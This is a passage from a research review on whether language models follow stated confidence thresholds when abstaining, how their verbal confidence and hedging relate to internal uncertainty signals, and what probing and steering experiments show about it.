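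This shows where the tendency to say "Unknown" appears, but not that earlier layers held the correct answer, which was not tested directly. The commercial models' written reasoning doesn't show that they had the correct answer either. When the models abstained, a separate classifier found that their reasoning supported the correct label in 40.6% of cases and the opposite label in 37.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

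## Whether models follow a stated confidence threshold

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date each time.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes models' continued guessing partly to grading. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can never lower the score. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The paper proposes adding an instruction to each question to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a stated threshold. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

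The penalty makes the threshold the break-even point. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns on average

*p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)*.

Since 1 − *t* is positive, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 for an answer with *p* = 0.8, and 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 for an answer with *p* = 0.7. (The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which would put the break-even point at two thirds.) At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and at *t* = 0 there is no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

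A stated threshold makes a sharper test than a request for caution, because it specifies which questions a model should answer, given its chances of being correct. Suppose a model's chances of answering five questions correctly are 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. It should answer the first three at *t* = 0.5, the first two at 0.75 and only the first at 0.9. Researchers can also change only the number in the prompt, so any change in abstention is a response to the number and not to the option to abstain.

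The test also requires more than access to an uncertainty signal, because the model must estimate a probability and compare it with *t*. A model that abstains more often at higher thresholds is not necessarily using its uncertainty, since it could be choosing the questions at random.

### Four frontier models

The same researchers later tried the rule on four frontier models from 2025, in a case study published in *Nature*. Dongsun Moon reports the four models' scores in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), next to results for small open models. In this version, abstaining scores *t*, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. Answering scores *p* on average, so it still beats abstaining exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. The table uses the penalty scale, on which a model that always abstains scores 0.

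| Model | Score at *t* = 0.75 | Score at *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.36 | −1.17 |
| Tulu 3 8B | −1.95 | −6.17 |

All four frontier models abstained more as *t* rose, so the stated threshold affected their behavior. But at these two thresholds, all four would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

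The score equals coverage × (accuracy − *t*)/(1 − *t*), where accuracy is measured only on the answered questions. A negative score therefore means that the model's answers were right less often than the threshold required. A score of −1 at *t* = 0.9 could come from answering every question with 80% accuracy or half of them with 70% accuracy. The score also doesn't show whether the model had an inflated estimate of *p* or failed to apply the threshold to an accurate estimate.

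A model's score says little about how it behaves. At *t* = 0.75, OLMo 3 scored close to GPT-5 by abstaining on 88% of its 200 questions and getting the other 24 all wrong. The frontier models answered a larger set of 4,326 similar questions with a different grader, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. None of the four small models that Moon ran on the 200 questions, including OLMo 3, abstained detectably more at *t* = 0.9 than at 0.75.

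### Penalties without a stated threshold

A prompt can also state the penalty for a wrong answer and leave the model to work out the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, did this with ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2. In their test, RiskEval, a correct answer earns 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100, which moved the break-even probability, λ/(1 + λ), from 9% to 99%.

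The models answered nearly everything at every penalty. They did so on school maths, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions on which most of their answers were wrong. Their stated confidence correctly stayed flat, because a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right, but they failed to adjust their decisions about whether to answer.

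GPT-5 mini on the science questions is the clearest case. Across penalties of 10 or more, its stated confidence averaged 86%, below the lowest break-even point of 91%. Its confidence was also fairly well calibrated, differing from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. Yet its decisions matched those implied by its confidence only 16% of the time.

Overconfidence can make a model's decisions agree more often with its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam at the same penalties, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted in line with its stated confidence 62% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-5 nano. But Gemini's stated confidence averaged 85% and was typically more than 70 points too high, so the rule often allowed its wrong answers. GPT-5 nano's averaged 51%, which gave it more chances to break the rule by answering when its confidence was too low.

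Wang and colleagues calculate that the models would have scored better if their stated confidence had determined when they abstained. For GPT-5 mini on Humanity's Last Exam, the normalised score at high penalties would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09. This is weak evidence that the stated confidence was useful, because always abstaining would have scored 0, and the same was true of all ten models on that exam. The science questions are stronger evidence that the models fail to use a signal they have, because stated confidence was a better guide there.

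Wang and colleagues added the sentence "Use your confidence to decide whether to answer or ABSTAIN" to the prompt and told the models to abstain if they were not confident enough. Abstention rates hardly changed, nor did the agreement between the models' decisions and their confidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a deep tendency to answer, which simple prompting can't override.

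That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. Both versions of the prompt also included the instruction "Provide your best answer", which discourages abstaining, and neither included the break-even probability. A model that took this instruction literally would behave much like one that could not use its confidence. The result does show that telling a model to consult its confidence can fail even when that confidence is informative.

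In other tests with stated payoffs, models responded to the payoffs, though usually only partly. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used multiple-choice questions with payoffs ranging from +1 for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one to +8 for right and −1 for wrong. According to Moon's summary, frontier models refused more as the penalty grew but departed from the choices that would maximise their score. They chose better when given the decision on its own, or when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value.

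In experiments by Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini abstained more often when the prompt offered a reward for abstaining, but the size of the reward made little difference. With the version of I-CALM without principles, the model answered 85% of questions when the prompt offered no points for abstaining and 69% when it offered 0.2 points.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) compared penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points on multiple-choice questions from which the correct option had been removed without telling the models. Moon reports that an instruction to abstain affected the models more than the size of the penalty did. A model that recognised that no option was right should abstain at every penalty, so insensitivity to penalty size is not necessarily a fault here. The exact wording of a prompt also matters. A threshold prompt that Kumaran and colleagues used on GPT-4o had little effect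 on Gemma 3 27B until they paraphrased it.

### Naming the reply

Moon's experiments try to separate the effect of an instruction's wording from the effect of the threshold number. To follow a threshold, a model must have the option to abstain and must apply the threshold to its probability of being correct. It must also have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. Moon tested each requirement with short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The tests used 12 checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from three stages of post-training in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

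The basic prompt stated the rule from the *Nature* case study, for example "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", and then the score for abstaining. At *t* = 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored below zero, from −0.23 to −1.08. The scores were low partly because the checkpoints got only 35 to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer.

Moon then added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." On 500 of the questions, this raised average abstention at *t* = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise abstention.

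| Model | Rule alone, *t* = 0.5 → 0.9 | With "I abstain" line, *t* = 0.5 → 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 24% → 19% | 93% → 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% → 68% | 97% → 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% → 3% | 82% → 78% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% → 66% | 79% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 59% | 88% → 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 19% | 63% → 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% → 14% | 38% → 41% |

Most of the effect of the line doesn't depend on a threshold. The line raised average abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule. Permission to say "I don't know", with no number, produced 55% abstention, far more than the full rule did at a threshold of 0.75. At that threshold, a rewording of the rule that gave "I don't know" as the reply produced 35% abstention, and one that only told the model to "abstain" produced 10%.

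These comparisons suggest that models abstain more readily when the prompt supplies the words for it. But the "I abstain" line also restricts the form of the reply, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Abstention fell to 9% with a line containing only a request for a short reply, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the result.

Abstention was already at 93% at the lower threshold, so it had little room to rise. Moon acknowledges this ceiling, but it can't explain all the results, because abstention under the rule alone started at 24% and still didn't rise. Four other models, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, abstained 38% to 66% of the time with the line, and the higher threshold raised those rates by at most 3.4 points.

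The size of the jump in abstention depends partly on the grading method. Another language model decided whether each reply was an abstention, and under the rule alone it often counted vague replies as abstentions even though they never openly declined. A simpler method, which looks for set phrases in the first sentence, put abstention at 14% on the full 1,000 questions, compared with about 20% for the model grader. The model grader was more accurate, matching 97% of checked labels in a random sample, compared with 84% for the simpler method. The higher threshold did not raise abstention under either method.

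### Decisions that contradict each other

Abstention rates can also hide changes on individual questions. If a model's estimate for a question stays the same, the model should never decline at one threshold and answer at a higher one. Declining at *t* = 0.5 implies that the estimate is below 0.5, and answering at 0.9 implies that it is above 0.9. No fixed estimate, even an inaccurate one, fits both decisions, so researchers can run this check without knowing the model's estimate.

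Moon applied this check to the rule alone at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. The checkpoints contradicted themselves in this way on 13.5% of questions on average. The figure was 30 to 40% for the three OLMo 3 checkpoints but only 1 to 3% for the OLMo 2 checkpoints. But OLMo 2 hardly ever abstained, and a model that always answers or always abstains passes the check automatically. The same caution applies to the 2% average with the "I abstain" line, and that average covers only three thresholds.

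A contradiction doesn't prove that the model ignored a stable estimate. The number in the prompt might have changed the estimate, or the decision might be nearly random. There is some evidence for the second possibility, because when Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions at *t* = 0.75, the final version of OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45 of them. Small differences between prompts could easily change decisions that vary this much.

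### Supplying the probability

If a model fails because it has no usable estimate, giving it one should help. Moon showed each checkpoint a question and its own answer, along with a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%". The prompt then gave the threshold rule and asked the model to choose whether to give the answer or abstain, so the model only had to compare two numbers.

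A model that follows the rule answers at *t* = 0.5 and abstains at *t* = 0.9 when the stated probability is 80%. It answers at both thresholds when the stated probability is 95%, and abstains at both when it is 40%. Moon's measure is the drop in the probability of answering between the two thresholds in cases where the rule requires a change, minus the drop in cases where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores *t* scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

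The measure is strict. A model that becomes gradually more willing to answer as the stated probability rises scores well below 1, even if its thresholds are correct. One fairly gradual increase of this kind would score 0.22, still far above the checkpoints' average.

A model's fitted threshold is the probability at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. When *t* went from 50% to 90%, this threshold rose from 55% to 68% for the final version of OLMo 3, about a third as far as it should have. For Tulu 3, it fell from 11% to 5%.

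The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints weighted their own P(True) for the answer about as heavily as the probability supplied in the prompt, so their results mix two estimates. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability, so its results are better evidence of trouble comparing a probability with the threshold.

The models did better when Moon removed the question and answer and described only "a quiz question" with a candidate answer. The average score rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints went from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* also found that models choose better when the decision is presented on its own. A model may be able to make the comparison in the abstract but not make it when given a real answer.

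A model that can apply the threshold when shown a real answer may still not apply it to its own estimates. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 on the version with questions, although each was tested on only 20 questions. When the same two models had to judge for themselves, their abstention rose by only about 3 points with the higher threshold.

The one small test of whether writing out reasoning first helps a model follow the threshold is inconclusive. OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model, abstained on 35% of 100 questions at *t* = 0.75 and 38% at 0.9. About a fifth of its replies ran out of space before reaching an answer, and Moon counted those as abstentions.

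### A cut-off that ignores the number

In principle, a model that follows the stated threshold could still abstain about equally often at different thresholds. With the "I abstain" line, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at *t* = 0.5. If it estimated its chance of being correct at below 50% on every one of them, it was also right to decline them at 0.9. When it had to answer, it got 32% of those questions right, so a low estimate would have been reasonable on average.

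It is less plausible that nearly every question warranted an abstention. Moon used the answer key to convert each checkpoint's P(True) into a probability. On average, 46% of the questions cleared the 0.5 threshold, and 71% of the answers to those questions were correct. The checkpoints could evidently produce information that would have justified many more answers, but their replies don't show whether they underestimated their chances of being right or never compared them with the threshold.

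With the line, the checkpoints chose well which questions to answer. At *t* = 0.75 they answered only 9% of the questions and got 84% of those right, compared with 47% when they had to answer everything. These averages correspond to a *d′* of roughly 1, so the checkpoints used some information about which answers were likely to be right. Moon also selected the same number of questions by highest P(True), which gave no clear improvement over the checkpoints' own choices.

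The cut-off stayed fixed as the stated threshold *t* rose. Accuracy on the answered questions was 82% at *t* = 0.5, 84% at 0.75 and 81% at 0.9, and coverage barely changed. This was far too cautious at 0.5, where any answer more likely to be right than wrong was worth giving, and not cautious enough at 0.9, where answers that are right 81% of the time lose points on average.

As with ordinary abstention prompts, how often a model answers is separate from how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model ranked 500 questions perfectly by its chance of being right and always answered the top 45. It would abstain on 91% of them at every threshold, so it would fail any test of whether it follows the stated threshold, even though it had complete access to the uncertainty signal. An abstention rate that stays the same across thresholds is therefore evidence about how a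 model sets its cut-off, but almost no evidence about whether it can tell which answers are doubtful.

The results are less clear without the line. With the rule alone, the checkpoints declined more correct answers on average than selection by P(True) would have at the same coverage. But this result varied widely between checkpoints and depended on how answers that differed between prompts were treated. Checkpoints answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Much of that confidence was close to 100% whether or not the answer was right, so the threshold could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

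## Whether asking for confidence draws on the internal signal

A model asked how sure it is has to report its internal uncertainty signal without acting on it. This should be easier than following a threshold, because the model doesn't have to compare its estimate with a number or withhold an answer. If the report reflects the signal, then a verbal instruction can at least get the model to use the signal in a report, and a model that still answers when it shouldn't is probably failing at a later step.

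### Ways of asking

Researchers call the confidence a model reports its verbal confidence, and they obtain it in several ways. They can ask for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct" in one reply. They can also show the model its finished answer and ask for a rating, either as a number or as a phrase such as "Highly likely", or ask for a rating without an answer.

Calibration depends heavily on the format used to elicit confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence) on MMLU exam questions. When the model rated its own answers, the error was 0.23 with P(True), 0.44 with phrases and 0.51 with percentages. In some cases, calibration improved when the prompt attributed the same answer to the user. *Calibration Is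 Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the request also changes the ratings, though less so in larger models.

The protocol can determine whether verbal confidence looks better or worse than token confidence, the probability a model gives to the words of its answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. They kept each answer and its verbal confidence fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured token confidence. When that text was the bare question, token confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.57. When it was the prompt that had produced the answer, the average was 0.76. Verbal confidence scored 0.70 in both cases, above the first figure and below the second. The ranking reversed by more than chance in 8 of the 20 combinations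 of model and question set.

Most of this change came from the instruction in the prompt. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, erased the advantage of verbal confidence. This is probably because a model often answers a bare question in a full sentence, which makes a two-word answer improbable whether or not it is right.

Kim and Kang also supplied answers and had the models rate their confidence in each. On average, the models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. Much of verbal confidence's AUROC of 0.70 may therefore come from differences in difficulty between questions. If so, verbal confidence would help a model abstain on hard questions, but not detect a wrong answer to a question that seems easy.

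### When the rating forms

In a separate study from the one on abstention, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B produces a confidence rating. Their prompt shows the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, then asks it to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The hidden state at the line break just after the answer can't reflect the request for a rating, which comes later in the text. If that state already contains a rating, the model formed it without being asked; if not, the model has to work it out after reading the request.

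In the first experiment, steering the model by adding a high-confidence vector at the line break raised its confidence rating, and adding a low-confidence vector lowered it. The effect was largest at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break or just before the answer had no effect.

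Next, the researchers replaced the hidden states of all the answer tokens with averages from other questions, and ratings that had been high fell to the lowest step. Restoring the original state at the line break alone, in a single layer, partly restored the ratings. In a separate test, they left the answer intact and replaced the state at the line break with an average, which partly disrupted the rating. These tests suggest that the state at the line break contributes to the rating but isn't its only source.

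Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break holds only a copy of the answer by swapping its state between questions. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised a low rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had less effect, so the state must carry information about confidence as well as the answer's content.

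Finally, they blocked attention between specific positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit. Blocking attention from the last token to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from the last token to the line break changed about 21%, mostly at layers 30 to 36. Blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers suggests that the model evaluates the answer, stores the result at the line break after it, and retrieves the result when asked for a rating.

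The evidence for storage is stronger than the evidence against a fresh evaluation. With the longer prompt, blocking the last token's access to the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. But the model can also attend to the question and answer from those tokens, so it might have evaluated the answer again at some of them. The researchers describe storage as the dominant route, but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters.

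The stored rating is more than a copy of token confidence. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra part as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the ratings were no better than token probability at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for token probability.

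This stored evaluation comes too late to affect whether a model declines if the model's first word determines that. The same is true of the strong correctness signal that Orgad and colleagues found at the answer itself.

### Ratings near the maximum

Small models often give almost the same confidence rating to every answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and told them to follow each answer with a confidence percentage. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95% or higher. Two models never gave a rating below 50%. The AUROC of the ratings ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

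A worded scale didn't help, and accuracy on the questions fell from between 59 and 76% to below 5% in five of the seven models. The prompt may have caused this drop. It asked the models to rate "the answer above" before they had given one, so they may have replied with a rating instead of an answer.

A second study by Cacioli, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), compared several signals in Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 other questions from the same trivia collection. Verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. The spread of probability over the first token of the reply reached 0.70, and probes at the last token of the answer reached 0.84 in a middle layer and 0.81 in the last layer. The model's token probabilities and activations therefore contained much better information about its errors than its ratings did.

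Small size doesn't fully explain the near-maximum ratings. Qwen 2.5 7B was one of the seven models in the first study, where every model gave ratings of 95% or higher at least 72% of the time. When Kumaran and colleagues had Qwen rate its finished answers in words, its expected calibration error was only 0.06. The error would be much higher if Qwen had given nearly every answer the maximum rating and gotten many wrong. But the AUROC of these ratings was 0.65, within the range Cacioli found. Asking differently seems to have corrected the general level of the ratings more than how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

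*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar split in a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. The model's stated probabilities ranked its forecasts about as well as a probe did (AUROC 0.758 versus 0.756). But forecasts it rated at 93% were right only 70% of the time, and its calibration error was about twice the probe's. The stated probabilities therefore contained the information about which forecasts were safer, and only their scale was wrong, which a user could allow for by setting a higher threshold. On questions from one unfamiliar news source, however, the AUROC of the stated probabilities fell to 0.59.

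### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models have an accurate signal but base their stated confidence on something else. They trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over repeated attempts, using hidden states from a prompt that asked only for an answer. They trained another to predict the model's confidence rating, using hidden states from a prompt that asked only for the rating. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions, and the second up to 85%. Yet the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

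A small cosine is weak evidence on its own, so Miao and Ungar also extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96 to 99% of its predictive power, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96%. This is better evidence that the ratings drew on little of the accuracy signal that a linear probe can read. But it is partly another way of describing poor calibration, because when confidence and accuracy are nearly unrelated, the same directions are unlikely to predict both.

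They also report that the directions for accuracy and confidence are less aligned when one prompt asks for both a rating and a solution. Using differences between average hidden states instead of probe weights, they found a cosine between the two directions of 0.26 when the model only gave a rating and −0.63 when it had to do both. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal may instead come from the upcoming task of solving the problem, or just from the different wording.

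For each maths problem, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target, then steered the model's stated confidence towards it. For Mistral 7B, this cut the expected calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. The hidden states therefore contained enough information for well-calibrated confidence ratings, although the probe, not the model, made the estimates.

These results and the account of stored confidence could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a rating after an answer, while Miao and Ungar asked before one, when no stored evaluation of the answer could exist. The two studies also measured different things, and tracing a rating to a stored evaluation doesn't show that the evaluation is accurate. Differences between models may also contribute, because the near-zero cosine comes from a small base model that hasn't been trained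 as an assistant. Comparing the accuracy and confidence directions in one model, at the line break after an answer, would help settle the question.

### Hedging as a direction

Most users judge a model's confidence from its wording rather than asking for a number. For example, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" sounds less certain than "Bournemouth". In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) defined verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing it. They prompted three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to express uncertainty, and had a larger model score the replies.

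They recorded the model's hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model began to reply. To find a direction for hedging, they subtracted the average state for questions that drew the most confident answers from the average for those that drew the most hedged ones. Directions from three question sets were very similar from the middle layers onwards. Adding the direction made replies more hedged, and subtracting it made them more assertive.

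Hedging was only loosely related to semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA and 0.05 on PopQA. Some of this mismatch is harmless. If every sample is "I don't know", the wording expresses high uncertainty, but the samples agree, so semantic entropy is low. Llama declined to answer 43% of the PopQA questions, which may explain much of the near-zero correlation there. The mismatch is harmful when a model's answers vary but each one sounds certain.

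Ji and colleagues found that semantic entropy and hedging together detected hallucinations better than either did alone. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was 0.72 for both together and 0.67 for each alone. The two measures therefore carry partly different information. This doesn't show that the mismatch between them is what predicts errors, since hedging alone did as well as semantic entropy.

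They then steered the models to hedge more when semantic uncertainty was high, which cut confident hallucinations by about 30% on average. Across the three question sets, Llama's rate of confident hallucinations fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. Its refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and its correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. If its other answers stayed the same, about a quarter of the new refusals replaced correct answers. With random refusals, that share would have been about 60%, so the new refusals were quite selective. This selectivity came from the measure of semantic uncertainty that controlled the steering, so steering equally on every question would not have produced it.

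### Hedging in ordinary prose

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, were the first to measure whether a model's hedges match its own uncertainty in this way. For each claim *A* in a reply, they compare how decisive the wording sounds with how confident the model is, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

*faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness(A) − confidence(A)|*.

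Confidence is the share of 20 further sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. If 8 of the 20 contradict the claim that Barack Obama was born in 1961, the model's confidence is 0.6. Stating the year without hedging has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6, while a hedge that a listener would take to mean "60% likely" scores 1. The researchers then average the scores so that every level of confidence counts equally, which gives a model that always sounds certain a score of 0.5.

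Five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt because they never hedged. Telling them to convey any uncertainty by "precisely hedging this answer" raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA, but most scores changed little. GPT-4 reached 0.63 when the prompt also included worked examples. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence. The models hedged some answers they were confident about and stated some uncertain ones without hedging.

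*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. Average scores were 0.36 to 0.54 when the prompt didn't ask the model to express uncertainty, and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple requests for each dataset. The exact wording of those requests made little difference. Average scores rose by up to 0.24 over a simple request when system prompts described the model as highly sensitive to its own confidence and gave examples of hedging language. Human raters preferred the resulting replies 83% of the time.

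A further test on PopQA separated the two parts of the prompt. Ranges show the results for prompts written by two different models.

| Model | Simple request | Hedging language only | Hedging language and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

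Between half and three quarters of the gain remained without the description of self-awareness. Supplying the phrases therefore seems to account for much of the gain, as naming the reply "I abstain" did for abstention.

However, the score can't show whether the models hedged more when they were less certain. Suppose a model hedged every answer equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5. Across confidence levels from 0 to 1, the average gap between its decisiveness and its confidence would be 0.25. It would score 0.75, the highest figure in the table, even though its hedges contained no information about which answers were doubtful. A prompt could therefore raise the score just by making a model less assertive in general, which is the counterpart of shifting the criterion for abstention.

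In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a model uses phrases such as "I think" consistently, even if it doesn't mean what a human would mean by them. A model that hedged uniformly would fail this test. For 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they calculated the average confidence behind each phrase on 11 datasets, again from agreement between sampled answers.

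A phrase's average confidence predicted the model's confidence on new questions from the same dataset with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. When the average came from a different dataset, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The averages for different phrases were close together, although the models' confidence usually ranged from 0 to 1.

Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly similar order across datasets, but much of this similarity came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It stayed the same for Qwen3-1.7B. So for most of these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge indicates confidence more reliably than which hedge it contains.

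## Experiments that vary the instruction and measure the signal

Most studies of abstention prompts look only at behaviour, and most studies of internal signals use a single prompt. To find out what an instruction does to a signal, researchers have to vary the instruction and examine the signal in the same models. Three studies come close. Two used questions that can't be answered from the material provided. The third used only answerable questions, and the models got many of them wrong.

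### A hint that the passage may lack the answer

Slobodkin and colleagues gave three open models of 11 to 30 billion parameters questions about passages, using two prompts. The plain prompt only asked for an answer. The other added a hint, in most cases an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The questions came from three datasets. SQuAD pairs questions with single paragraphs. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and the researchers made some unanswerable by swapping in a similar paragraph that lacked the answer. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and for the unanswerable ones, the paragraphs lack at least one of these facts.

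For each model, question set and prompt, the researchers trained a linear probe on 800 examples, using the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply. The table shows F1 scores for Flan-T5. The last column is the score of a model that always abstains, calculated from the number of questions of each kind.

| Question set | Replies, plain → hint | Probe, plain → hint | Always abstaining |
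|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 37.3 → 91.5 | 89.9 → 89.4 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7 → 85.6 | 86.1 → 86.2 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 8.2 → 74.7 | 77.5 → 77.3 | 57.4 |

On Natural Questions, the hint raised the F1 of the model's replies from 5.7 to 85.6, while the probe's F1 stayed at about 86. The probe's score also changed by about a point or less in seven of the other eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was OPT-IML, the largest model, on MuSiQue, where the probe's score rose from 75.5 to 84.9 with the hint, but the replies reached only 54.1.

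The score of 85.6 is only 4 points higher than the 81.6 that a model would have scored by always abstaining, because 69% of the Natural Questions items were unanswerable. But Flan-T5's abstentions with the hint were highly selective, according to rates estimated from the published scores on the assumption that every abstention on an unanswerable question counted as correct. On Natural Questions, it abstained on 3% of the unanswerable questions without the hint and 81% with it. With the hint, it also abstained on 18% of the answerable ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.8. On SQuAD, the hint raised abstention from 23% to 87% on unanswerable questions and from under 1% to about 3% on answerable ones, for a *d′* of about 3.0 with the hint.

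The models may have been just as selective without the hint. Flan-T5 made almost no needless abstentions on SQuAD under the plain prompt, so its *d′* was already at least 1.7 and could have been 3.0 or higher. The hint could have produced the whole improvement by lowering the criterion for abstaining. In that case, the model was already using the signal to decide, but its criterion was so high that it rarely abstained.

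Another of their experiments fits this explanation. A model can build several candidate replies in parallel and output the most probable one. Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 50.1 on SQuAD when it did this with three candidates under the plain prompt. Its F1 rose to 65.4 when the researchers accepted an abstention anywhere among the three. This suggests that even without a hint, abstaining was often among the model's top candidates when it output an answer instead.

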